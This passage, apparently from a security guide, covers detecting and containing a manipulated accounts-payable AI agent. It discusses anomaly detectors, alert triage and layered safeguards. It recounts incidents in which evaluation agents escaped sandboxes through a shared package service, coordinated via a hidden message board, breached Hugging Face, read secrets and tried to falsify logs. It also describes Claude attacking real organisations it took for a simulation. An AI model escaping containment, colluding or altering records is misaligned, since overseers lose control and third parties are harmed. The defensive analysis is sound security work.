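A tripwire is a fixed rule about something that no legitimate task should touch. The company could create a record for a fictitious supplier, Ashdown Fixings, which has no orders and sends no invoices. If the agent opens that record while paying an invoice, somebody may be using the agent to copy the supplier list. OpenAI is adding decoys like this to its research systems but gives no detection rates for them.

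Tripwires should cause few false alarms, but they catch only attackers who touch them. The builder also has to keep decoys out of ordinary searches. Otherwise, when a clerk asks for a list of all suppliers, the agent will open the decoy Ashdown record and trigger a false alarm.

### Rules over sequences

Some attacks consist of calls that look harmless one at a time. A sequence rule judges each call by what came before it:

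1. The software reduces each tool call to an event with the details the rule needs, such as "payment to account 902".
2. It keeps the earlier events that matter, such as approvals, refusals and account lookups.
3. When a new event arrives, it checks whether the history meets the rule's condition.
4. If the condition isn't met, it raises an alert.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote such rules in a formal logic that can also limit the time between events. For example, a rule can accept consent given 12 hours ago but reject it after 48 hours. Their five general rules required prior approval for taking destructive actions, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

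The rules were tested on recorded runs, with no agent running. They flagged 71.8% of the 483 attack chains in STAC, a benchmark whose attacks build up over several ordinary-looking tool calls. On AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of benign runs (36 of 123). Both rates were highest on the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

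The false alarms came mainly from the logs. AgentDojo's user gives only one instruction, at the start, and can't approve anything later, so a rule that requires approval for payments flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have given the same results. The logs also had no timestamps, so the researchers could test time limits only on examples they had written themselves.

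Approvals do appear in recordings of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But the recordings contain no labelled attacks, so they can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch. The accounts-payable log contains both approvals and times, which should reduce false alarms, but the company can't determine by how much from the replay study.

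More specific rules helped even with poor logs. One rule flagged only payments to accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, it reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% of benign runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 benign runs, but across all the models, the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs. The account data has to come from lookups the agent actually made, because planted text can imitate it.

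Detection rules must fire early enough to prevent harm. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically just one call before. A person couldn't respond that quickly, so the software would have to hold the next call automatically.

The accounts-payable policy engine already checks the account before each payment. Sequence rules can also detect patterns that no single check covers, such as a refused payment to an account followed within a week by a request to put that account on file. The forged Harlow invoice would have triggered this rule as soon as the agent asked to change the bank details.

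### Learning what normal runs look like

Instead of describing attacks, a detector can learn the usual patterns from past runs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tested this on a clinic agent and on a procurement agent for a car manufacturer. The procurement agent reads a request, finds the responsible division, checks the budget and submits the request through the right channel. TraceAegis works as follows:

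1. A gateway records the tool calls and results of normal runs. It doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning.
2. An algorithm assigns each tool to a level according to where it occurs in those runs. Tools that can occur in either order share a level.
3. The algorithm splits each run into short paths through the levels. For example, a clinic visit that involves two departments becomes two paths.
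4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each path normally occurs, such as which symptoms lead to orthopaedics.
5. For a new run, the software checks whether each path has occurred before. If so, a model checks whether the usual conditions hold. A failure at either point raises an alert.

Sharing levels prevents false alarms about harmless changes of order, which is the main problem with detectors built for fixed programs.

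For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. With the two best models, TraceAegis caught 93.3% of the abnormal procurement runs. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 6–7% of benign runs. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it caught 86.3% of abnormal runs and wrongly flagged only about 1% of benign runs.

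TraceAegis caught all 150 procurement runs with an unfamiliar order of calls. It did less well when the order was familiar but the content was wrong, such as sending a request for services to the equipment division. The best models caught 130 of 150 such runs and the weakest caught 64. An unfamiliar order can also be legitimate, so a company whose past runs don't cover all its normal work should expect more false alarms.

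TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order of calls made by a working agent at a technology company, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that test. This agent and the two in the benchmark follow fairly fixed workflows, as the accounts-payable agent does. An agent with an open-ended job would be harder to model.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a detector for groups of agents. It represents agents and tools as points in a graph and their messages and calls as lines between them. A language model reads the system's configuration and predicts normal paths and likely attack paths, and security experts correct its predictions. During operation, classifiers check each point and line for hidden instructions while the software looks for known attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but the classifiers find nothing in its contents, they check it again with stricter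 settings. If they still find nothing, a person reviews it.

The researchers rejected the simpler design of treating every unpredicted path as an attack because it would cause too many false alarms. They report that their system detected the attacks in two case studies, but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Model reviewers of whole runs

A second model can read an entire run and judge whether the agent's actions fit its task. It can connect a document the agent read early in the run with a payment the agent drafted much later, unlike a reviewer that approves one action at a time.

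AgentSight collects evidence about an agent's behaviour for a second model to review. It captures the agent's exchanges with its own model and records the programs, files and network connections the agent uses. To link these actions to the exchanges, it checks which process started each action, whether the action closely followed a model response, and whether the action and the response contain the same file name, address or command. The second model then reads the combined record, explains what happened and rates the risk.

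Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent that followed a link to a web page with hidden instructions and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewer flagged the upload because it didn't fit the task of building a program. In another case, it detected an agent repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. These few successful cases show that the method can work, but they are not enough to tell how often it does.

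OpenAI has used a model reviewer on a much larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. A security team can handle that rate, which is at most about one alert in 10,000 runs. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this comparison can't count harmful runs that both the employees and the monitor missed.

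A reviewer can catch many more anomalies when given a profile of normal runs. On the procurement runs, GPT-OSS-120B caught 49% of anomalies by itself and 93.3% as part of TraceAegis, although its false alarms rose from about 2% to 6%.

Model reviewers can also miss an agent's failure to do something it should have done. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark in which unfulfilled duties outnumbered forbidden actions, and off-the-shelf models identified at most 49% of the problems. For example, a reviewer of the accounts-payable agent might not notice that it ignored a credit note. Since the record contains text from outsiders, reviewers should not be able to use tools or cancel another detector's alert.

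| Detector | Tested on | Harmful or abnormal runs caught | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sequence rules, Kekatos and colleagues | AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| The same rules | STAC | 71.8% | No benign runs |
| Rule on unfamiliar accounts | AgentDojo banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B, Liu and colleagues | Procurement agent | 93.3% | About 6% |
| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Procurement agent | 86.3% | About 1% |
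| GPT-OSS-120B alone | Procurement agent | 49.0% | About 2% |
| *SentinelAgent* | Two case studies | Not reported as a rate | Not reported |
| AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | One injection attack | The one attack | Not reported |

The procurement anomalies are easier to compare with each other than with the AgentDojo attacks, which successfully deceived an agent.

### Why most alerts are false

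Axelsson illustrates the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that most positive results come from healthy people.

Harmful actions by agents are rare too. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

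```text
true alerts       10 × 0.9          = 9
false alerts      999,990 × 0.001   ≈ 1,000
share that is true     9 / 1,009    ≈ 0.9%
```

Reviewing these alerts at four minutes each would take 67 hours of work a day. Perfect detection would add only one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false ones.

By the same reasoning, the Gemini version of TraceAegis is probably the better choice for the accounts-payable agent, even though it catches fewer anomalies in the benchmark than the GPT-OSS-120B version. Suppose one of every 1,000 invoices is forged and the detector performs as it did on procurement. At 300 invoices a day, the GPT-OSS-120B version would raise about 18 false alerts a day and the Gemini version would raise three. Either would raise a true alert roughly every four working days. A clerk is more likely to investigate alerts properly when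 there are three a day than when there are 18.

**Grouping by session.** An attack often needs several steps, so a detector can wait for two alerts in the same session. Suppose the million actions come from 20,000 sessions of 50 actions each, and the ten harmful actions belong to two attacks of five steps. If errors are independent, the chance of at least two false alerts in a benign session is:

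```text
1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 ≈ 0.0012
```

The company would then review about 24 benign sessions and, almost always, both attacks. About 8% of alerts would point to real attacks, up from 0.9%. In practice, one odd invoice can cause several false alerts, so the improvement would be smaller. A harmful action that takes a single step would never reach two alerts, so serious signals, such as an opened decoy, should raise an alert by themselves.

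**Combining signals.** Two different signals can provide stronger evidence than one. The likelihood ratio of a signal is its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, and independent signals multiply:

```text
odds after both signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2
                        = 1/100,000 × 900 × 900 ≈ 8
```

Two independent signals, each as good as the detector above, would together produce about eight true alerts and one false alert a day. But signals are rarely independent. A new supplier, for example, has both an unfamiliar account and no history of amounts. If one in ten false alerts from the first signal also triggered the second, there would be about 100 false alerts a day, and only 7.5% of alerts would be true. Builders should therefore combine signals that have different causes, such as an unfamiliar account and a retry after refusal.

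*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alert costs too much when attackers are rare, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. The accounts-payable agent can accommodate such a delay because a payment draft doesn't go out until the next day's payment run.

### What a baseline can miss

An attacker can stay below every alert threshold by changing the agent's behaviour a little at a time. Suppose the agent normally opens 310 supplier records a day, and a planted note leads it to open ten more. No single run looks unusual, and if the company recalculates its baseline every week, the new baseline will soon include the extra records.

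A running total can reveal the change. Each day, the software adds the number of records above 315, or subtracts the shortfall, without letting the total fall below zero:

```text
total today = max(0, total yesterday + records opened today − 315)
```

At 320 records a day, the total rises by five a day and passes an alert limit of 50 on the eleventh day. Random variation will make the alert come earlier or later. The company should also compare each month with a fixed reference period, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

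There is little research on how well detectors find slow attacks. Among the 116 papers in Chu's survey, which extends to April 2026, no benchmark tested attacks that build up across sessions.

Some attacks look like authorised work. In one of SentinelAgent's case studies, an e-mail assistant sent a fraudulent reply using the same sequence of agents and tools as a legitimate one, so the detector had to examine the messages and tool arguments. Sometimes those look normal too. Without the warehouse's records, for example, anomaly detection can't catch an ordinary-looking invoice for undelivered goods.

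**Retraining on contaminated data.** A baseline built from recent runs may include an attack that nobody has found yet. Suppose a planted note causes early payments to Harlow for a month, and the company then retrains the detector on that month's runs. Early payment then becomes part of the baseline. With TraceAegis, this error could persist, because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test this case.

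The company can reduce the risk by waiting perhaps 60 days before it uses runs for training, so that suppliers have time to complain. It should leave out runs connected to an incident, including later runs that used the same planted note. It should also keep a set of known attacks and reject any new baseline that no longer flags them. Behaviour shouldn't automatically count as normal because a clerk dismissed an alert about it, since an attacker could then benefit from hurried dismissals.

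### Severity and the authority to stop

An alert is useful only if somebody knows what to do with it. The company should decide in advance how serious each kind of alert is, who handles it and what happens if nobody answers.

| Severity | Example | Immediate effect | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One unusually long run | None | A clerk, in the daily review |
| Medium | An unusual amount from a supplier with recent changes to its contacts | The engine holds that payment | A clerk, before the payment run |
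| High | Repeated attempts to add refused accounts | The engine holds all payments to new accounts | The person on call, within 30 minutes |
| Critical | An opened decoy, or a payment draft missing from the log | The agent stops and the payment run waits | Security and finance together |

The deadline for high-severity alerts follows a rule in OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI introduced the rule after responders had investigated an early alert and let the evaluation continue. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

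This rule applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to uncertainty. Without it, an agent tends to keep running when an investigation finds nothing definite. But the rule suits only rare, serious alerts. If each of the thousand daily false alerts in the earlier example required a pause, the agents would hardly work.

An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, so an hour could pass before the agent is paused. The accounts-payable agent takes about 375 actions in an hour if it spreads its 3,000 daily actions over eight hours. That delay is acceptable for payments that go out the next day, but not for instant payments. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond soon.

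Any clerk who works with the accounts-payable agent should be able to pause it without asking a manager. A mistaken pause delays work by a few hours, while waiting for permission could mean losing a payment run. Restarting the agent should need two people, one from finance and one from security, because a manipulated clerk could otherwise restart it while an attacker still controls it. OpenAI similarly plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

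Attackers might also trigger pauses on purpose, for example by sending strange invoices at the end of every month. For most alerts about a single message, the company should hold that sender's invoices and let the agent continue processing the rest.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because a manipulated model may ignore the message. The company needs to act through the systems around it, in roughly this order:

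1. **Block new actions.** The policy engine denies every tool call, including calls from sub-agents, and finance holds the payment run. A clerk checks any approval still marked "prepared".
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The normal configuration destroys the sandbox and workspace after each invoice, so a serious alert must suspend that deletion. The company saves copies of them, the agent's notes and the inference server's session details, and sends the latest log hash to its separate store.
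3. **Revoke credentials.** Administrators cancel the keys at the mail, order and payment systems, along with any sessions those keys opened. Deleting the proxy's copy would stop the agent but not a thief who had already copied a key. If a key may already be in a thief's hands, this should happen before the copying.
4. **Find what else the incident affected.** Investigators use the log to trace other payments, notes and approvals that relied on the same message or account.
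5. **Repair and restart.** The company restores clean notes, issues new keys and fixes whatever let the attack through. It then lets the agent work for a while with a clerk checking every payment.

OpenAI followed some of these steps on 5 July 2026, when it discovered that its agents had taken over a server that supplied software packages. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents found another route to the internet through a separate flaw in the same software. The company running the accounts-payable agent should therefore close the route the attacker used and check for other ways to achieve the same goal before restarting the agent.

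## Making the layers work together

Suppose the forged Harlow Packaging invoice arrives by e-mail while all six safeguards are running. The e-mail asks the company to pay £3,200 for order 4471 into a new account ending in 902. White text in the attached PDF tells the agent to update Harlow's bank details without replying.

### The forged invoice from start to finish

| Safeguard | What it works from | What it does | What it passes on |
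|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | The PDF, alone in a new microVM | Extracts the figures, with no network or keys within reach | An amount, an order number and an account number |
| Memory zones | The e-mail, those three fields and Harlow's verified record | Label the e-mail and the fields "untrusted"; let the agent read the record but not change it | Two account numbers, 902 and 118, with different labels |
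| Permission checks | The agent's request to pay 902, then its request to change the bank details | Deny the payment under rule 2; hold the change under rule 5 | A refusal to the agent and a request to a clerk |
| Escalation | A form with both account numbers, the source and the effect | A clerk phones Harlow, learns that it hasn't changed banks, and refuses | A block on further requests to add 902 |
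| Action log | Every proposed call, rule result and decision | Stores them where the agent can't change them | Records for the detector and for investigators |
| Anomaly detection | The log records as they arrive | Matches the refused payment with the request to add the same account | An alert, after which the engine holds the sender's other invoices |

The hidden text never reaches the agent's model, because the harness accepts only three fields from the worker that opens the PDF. The e-mail's visible text does reach the model, which treats it as true. Although none of the company's software recognises the fraud, the company loses nothing, because the engine compares two account numbers, the detector matches two events, and the clerk makes a phone call.

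The log and the detector run alongside the other safeguards, so the alert can arrive before the clerk opens the request. The harness should then note on the form that the engine has just blocked a payment to the same account. A clerk who reads that note is less likely to treat the change as routine.

The safeguards can also pass on a false fact. Suppose that in the February fraud, the clerk Reed had approved account 902 without phoning Harlow. The system would then have created a "verified" record for the account, and rule 2 would have allowed the payment. The log would have shown an authorised tool call, and the detector would not have flagged the run. All three safeguards would have worked as designed but given the wrong result, because they relied on Reed's approval.

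The only remaining restraint on the thief was the £2,000 limit on payments to recently verified accounts, and the £1,900 invoice was below it. That limit lapses 30 days after verification, so the thief could have collected larger sums if Harlow had been slower to complain. The supplier database could notify the supplier's existing contact whenever an account changes, which would work even if both the agent and the clerk had been fooled.

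### What each layer needs from the others

The accounts-payable safeguards depend on one another in these ways:

```text
isolation    -> log           the agent's code can't reach the log store
permissions  -> log           each decision becomes a record
log          -> detection     the detector reads the records
detection    -> permissions   an alert lowers the limits
labels       -> permissions   rule 2 needs a "verified" account
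permissions  -> escalation    the engine decides what a clerk reviews
escalation   -> labels        a clerk's approval makes an account "verified"
```

Labels, permissions and escalation form a loop, because an approval can change a label. In the February fraud, a careless approval turned an untrusted account number into a trusted one. Permissions, the log and detection form another loop. An attacker who could write false log records could make the detector treat their behaviour as normal. Alerts should therefore only tighten the engine's limits automatically, and a person should have to loosen them.

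The builder must also decide what happens when part of the system is out of service.

| Out of service | What the rest of the system should do |
|---|---|
| Launcher for the microVMs | The harness queues invoices with attachments and never opens them itself |
| Policy engine | The proxy refuses every tool call |
| Reviewers | The engine refuses held actions at their deadline; other payments continue |
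| Labels | The engine treats unlabelled content as untrusted, so rule 2 denies every payment |
| Log store | The engine refuses payments and changes to bank details |
| Detector | The engine stops payments to recently verified accounts, and finance delays the payment run until the detector has caught up with the log |

A broken detector is easy to overlook because a working one also produces no alerts when nothing is wrong. The company can send a harmless test record through the log every hour and page somebody if the expected alert doesn't appear.

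These rules are safe, but they make the agent less reliable. Five of the six outages stop or delay most payments. If each of those five components is down 0.5% of the time, and the outages are independent, at least one is down about 2.5% of the time, or roughly six working days a year. Many of these outages would end before the daily payment run. For the others, the company needs a manual procedure, such as having two employees enter urgent payments directly. Without one, somebody under pressure will probably switch off whichever safeguard is blocking payments.

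### Why the miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose three layers miss 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, the combined miss rate is:

```text
0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001 = 0.1%
```

Now suppose that in 2% of attacks, a shared fault disables all three layers at once. The layers still miss 10%, 20% and 5% overall, so their miss rates in the remaining 98% of attacks must be slightly lower. For the layer that misses 10%, the rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2%. The others come to 18.4% and 3.1%. The combined miss rate is now:

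```text
0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 × 0.184 × 0.031 ≈ 0.020 = 2.0%
```

Out of 10,000 attacks, about 205 succeed instead of 10. Testing each layer separately would give the same three results in both cases, so it couldn't reveal the shared fault.

| Design | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Three layers with independent failures | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared fault in 2% of attacks | 2.0% |
| The same, plus a layer that misses 10% and has the same fault | 2.0% |
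| The same, plus a layer that misses 50% but doesn't have the fault | 1.0% |
| Three layers, with the shared fault cut to 1% of attacks | 1.1% |

A mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons is therefore worth more here than a good one with the same weakness. The 2% figure is also optimistic if attackers can choose their method, because an attacker who knows about the shared fault can aim every attack at it.

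### Common causes in the accounts-payable design

A fault that disables several layers at once is called a common-cause failure. In the accounts-payable design, the proxy is an obvious candidate for such a fault because it holds every credential, shares a machine with the policy engine and carries the records to the log. An attacker who took over that machine could draft payments without a policy check and add false records to the log.

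The builder can reduce this risk by moving the policy engine to a second machine and having it sign each approved draft. If the payment system accepts only signed drafts, control of the proxy is no longer enough to make a payment. The payment system should also have its own rule against paying accounts that aren't on file. For the daily comparison with the log, finance should fetch the list of payments with a separate login.

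A shared credential causes a similar problem. If the agent, the log store and the detector all use the same administrator key, anyone who steals it can make a payment, delete the record and silence the alert. Each component needs its own key, with only the permissions its job requires.

An administrator can also be a common cause of failure. If one administrator can edit the rules, the log and the detector's thresholds, dishonesty or a stolen password is enough to defeat all three. The company could put a different team in charge of the log store and require finance to approve changes to the payment rules.

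Using one model as both agent and reviewer creates a less visible link between the two layers, since the same e-mail may fool both. Using a different model for the reviewer helps, and so does giving it different information. The e-mail can't mislead a reviewer that receives only the supplier record and the proposed call.

Several safeguards can also depend on one mistaken belief. In July 2026, Willison described three incidents that Anthropic found after reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left access available. Claude broke into real organisations that it took for part of the exercise. The false belief that there was no internet access explained both the missing network block and Claude's lack of restraint.

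### When layers get in each other's way

Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, runs in a virtual machine that contains it but also hides its activity from the customer's endpoint security tools, which monitor a company's computers for signs of attack. Anthropic explains that Cowork appears in those tools as one opaque process. This is a problem for customers whose compliance rules depend on seeing inside every machine, and exporting logs afterwards only partly solves it. Anthropic advises builders to raise the issue with security teams early.

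Putting a monitoring sensor inside the microVM would make activity there visible again, but it would also expose the sensor and its credentials to whatever the agent runs. Another option is to monitor the boundary. For the accounts-payable worker, the launcher can record which file went in, how long the worker ran and what came out. This misses events inside the microVM, which is acceptable because the worker has no network access or keys and can return only three short fields.

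A safeguard can also block the response to an attack. Willison reports that, in tests, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got a harmful program past Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. In a few runs, the agent noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Emergency stops therefore need a route that bypasses both the agent and its reviewer. When a clerk pauses the accounts-payable agent, the command should go straight to the policy engine and the launcher.

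Detection and escalation take up the same people's time. If an alert lowers the payment limit and sends 60 more payments a day to the clerks, reviewing them at four minutes each adds four hours of work a day. The clerks will probably become less careful just when an attack is most likely. A lowered limit should therefore apply, where possible, only to the suppliers or accounts in the alert, and it should have a date on which somebody must renew or lift it.

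### What OpenAI's sandboxes shared

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is the best-documented case of several safeguards failing together. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and, for many tasks, without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so the company let them use Artifactory, a package service it hosted on its research network. OpenAI said this was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside world and make installation more reliable. But the service linked sandboxes that OpenAI wanted to keep separate.

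Many workloads used the same credential for the package service. When agents share a credential, a service can't distinguish between them or give one fewer rights than another. Agents found a flaw that turned this credential into administrator access, and any workload that held the credential could exploit it.

The package service had its own internet connection for downloading software, so an agent that could misuse the service could reach the internet through it. The network block on the sandboxes depended on the service's code being secure, and that code contained flaws nobody had known about.

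Agents could also write to the service's storage and read what other agents had written. They used it as a message board, although most were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

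Each of these choices was convenient and fairly ordinary, but together they made identity separation, the network block and the isolation between agents all depend on one piece of software.

OpenAI had also removed most of the other layers. It had switched off its production safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do at their best. Its monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running either, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sandbox therefore had to contain, largely by itself, models whose assigned task was to attempt cyberattacks.

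### Three warnings

OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to an evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
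| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed evaluations on 7 July |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had found the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the compromise as a security flaw in one service. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect, and agents were leaving each other messages again by 8 July.

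Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher about the response in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, calling the rebuild a band-aid and criticising OpenAI for leaving a publicly known operating system flaw unpatched for weeks. Agents used such a flaw on 19 July to reach further into OpenAI's own network.

A monitoring alert arrived at 12:03 UTC that day. By 14:43, agents were reading secrets from a central store, but responders did not begin to stop the evaluation until 17:37. If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI later adopted had applied to this alert, staff would have had to pause the activity about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

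Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the tool. Detection depended on isolation because an escaped agent could reach the credentials.

The accounts-payable company can apply this to its own alerts. When a clerk dismisses one, the record should stay attached to the supplier or component concerned so the next responder finds it. A second alert about the same component within a month should count as one level more serious. Someone must also be responsible for checking whether separate alerts have the same cause.

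### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs several independent, overlapping controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It has changed or is changing each of the parts that failed together.

| Before the incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| Many workloads shared a credential | OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July |
| The package service linked the sandboxes to the internet | OpenAI removed the service from these sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing others like it |
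| Agents ran in containers | High-risk code must run in virtual machines |
| Network limits could fail with the package service | One set of controls applies at the sandbox and a separate set at the surrounding cluster |
| Reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations | They must cover all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI also wants to prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network limits. This matters as much as having two sets of controls, because if one administrator account could switch off both, they would share another cause of failure.

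The new design has already had a setback. In late September, according to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The network limits had failed again, but this time the company did not let the work continue.

### What OpenAI says would have caught it

Three safeguards were missing in July. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It says its automatic reviewer of agent actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. It also says that using the harness and instructions from its products can reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation by a factor of over 100.

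These are OpenAI's own retrospective tests. The company improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, an advantage the monitors won't have in the next incident. Wijk and colleagues state that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

A page to the security team would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had far more than a day to act after the alert of 27 June, but the evaluation continued. The 100-fold reduction is more encouraging, but applied crudely to the 700 agents that joined the attack, it would leave about seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

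Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions because they expected an automated scorer to read it. Accounts also differ on whether these attempts changed the logs. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different copies of the record. Either way, the attempts are another reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach.

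### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Many security practitioners think OpenAI simply built a poor sandbox. Keirstead, one critic, told The Stack that agents should have asked an outside person or agent for packages, which would then appear in a read-only folder. He also asked why the environment had any way out, and said that high-security tests commonly use a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped with the right harness, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

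TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* makes the same case in more detail. Its author runs Coder, which has a commercial interest in the infrastructure agents run on. He uses a public scale that rates each sandbox boundary from 0 to 4. A boundary gets a 2 if code inside can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, and a 4 if the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox at all. Based on public information, he gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2.

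Keirstead's design would probably have prevented this incident. With read-only packages and no shared service, the agents would have had no message board and no route to the internet through that service. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, agrees that known methods would have been enough in July, but argues that controlling agents isn't a solved problem because the methods will have to improve as the agents do.

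Some evidence suggests that ordinary sandboxes are already too weak for the most capable agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine couldn't contain a model specialised in cybersecurity. Even a harmless feature such as a display gave the model more code to attack. Builders can remove such features, as microVMs largely do, but they can't be sure they have found every flaw.

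The agent's own behaviour then matters too. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%, which at best would lower a rate of one third to about 1.3%. Because the weaknesses were deliberate, the results don't show how often real sandboxes have holes, but they suggest that the model can be a useful second layer when a sandbox has one.

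Green's reply applies even to a sandbox without flaws. He points out that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Agents in ordinary use share e-mail, Slack and documents, which can carry instructions in the same way. A company can remove a package cache from a test environment, but an agent whose job is to read e-mail needs access to it.

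CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to merge. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and limits on its authority determine what it may do there. TechRadar's author also concedes that the scale he recommends doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly a person learns of an anomaly. Weaknesses in those two areas let the July incident continue after the first warnings.

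For the accounts-payable agent, the critics are right about the worker that opens attachments, which works without a network, shared storage or credentials. But the harness has to read strangers' e-mails and draft payments, and the forged Harlow invoice travels only through channels the company opened on purpose. To stop it, the company needs a verified account number and a clerk who makes the phone call.

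## Testing the whole system

The six safeguards should stop the forged Harlow invoice, but the company has to check that they do before the agent handles real money. It needs a test copy of the whole system, with invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no money, because an attack that succeeds in a test on the live system can do real damage.

### What must never happen

The builder first lists the outcomes the company won't accept. Each should be something a tester can look up in a system the agent doesn't control:

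- The payment system holds a draft to an account that no clerk has verified by phone.
- The payment system holds two drafts for one invoice.
- A supplier's prices or bank details reach somebody outside the company.
- The agent changes a rule, an approval or a log record.

Testers should look for these outcomes even when the agent finishes its task. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of office work in which agents often produced a correct result but also took an unauthorised action.

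### A test procedure

**Testers should test each layer separately.** To test the policy engine, they send it a prepared call to pay account 902, bypassing the model. If they e-mailed a forged invoice instead and the model ignored it, the engine would go untested. To test the sandbox, they run a hostile script in the worker. To test escalation, they slip an occasional forged request into the clerks' normal queue.

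The tester runs the same attacks with every layer on, then repeats them with one layer off at a time. If switching a layer off doesn't change the results, either another layer stops the same attacks or the one switched off doesn't work. Testing that layer alone shows which explanation is correct.

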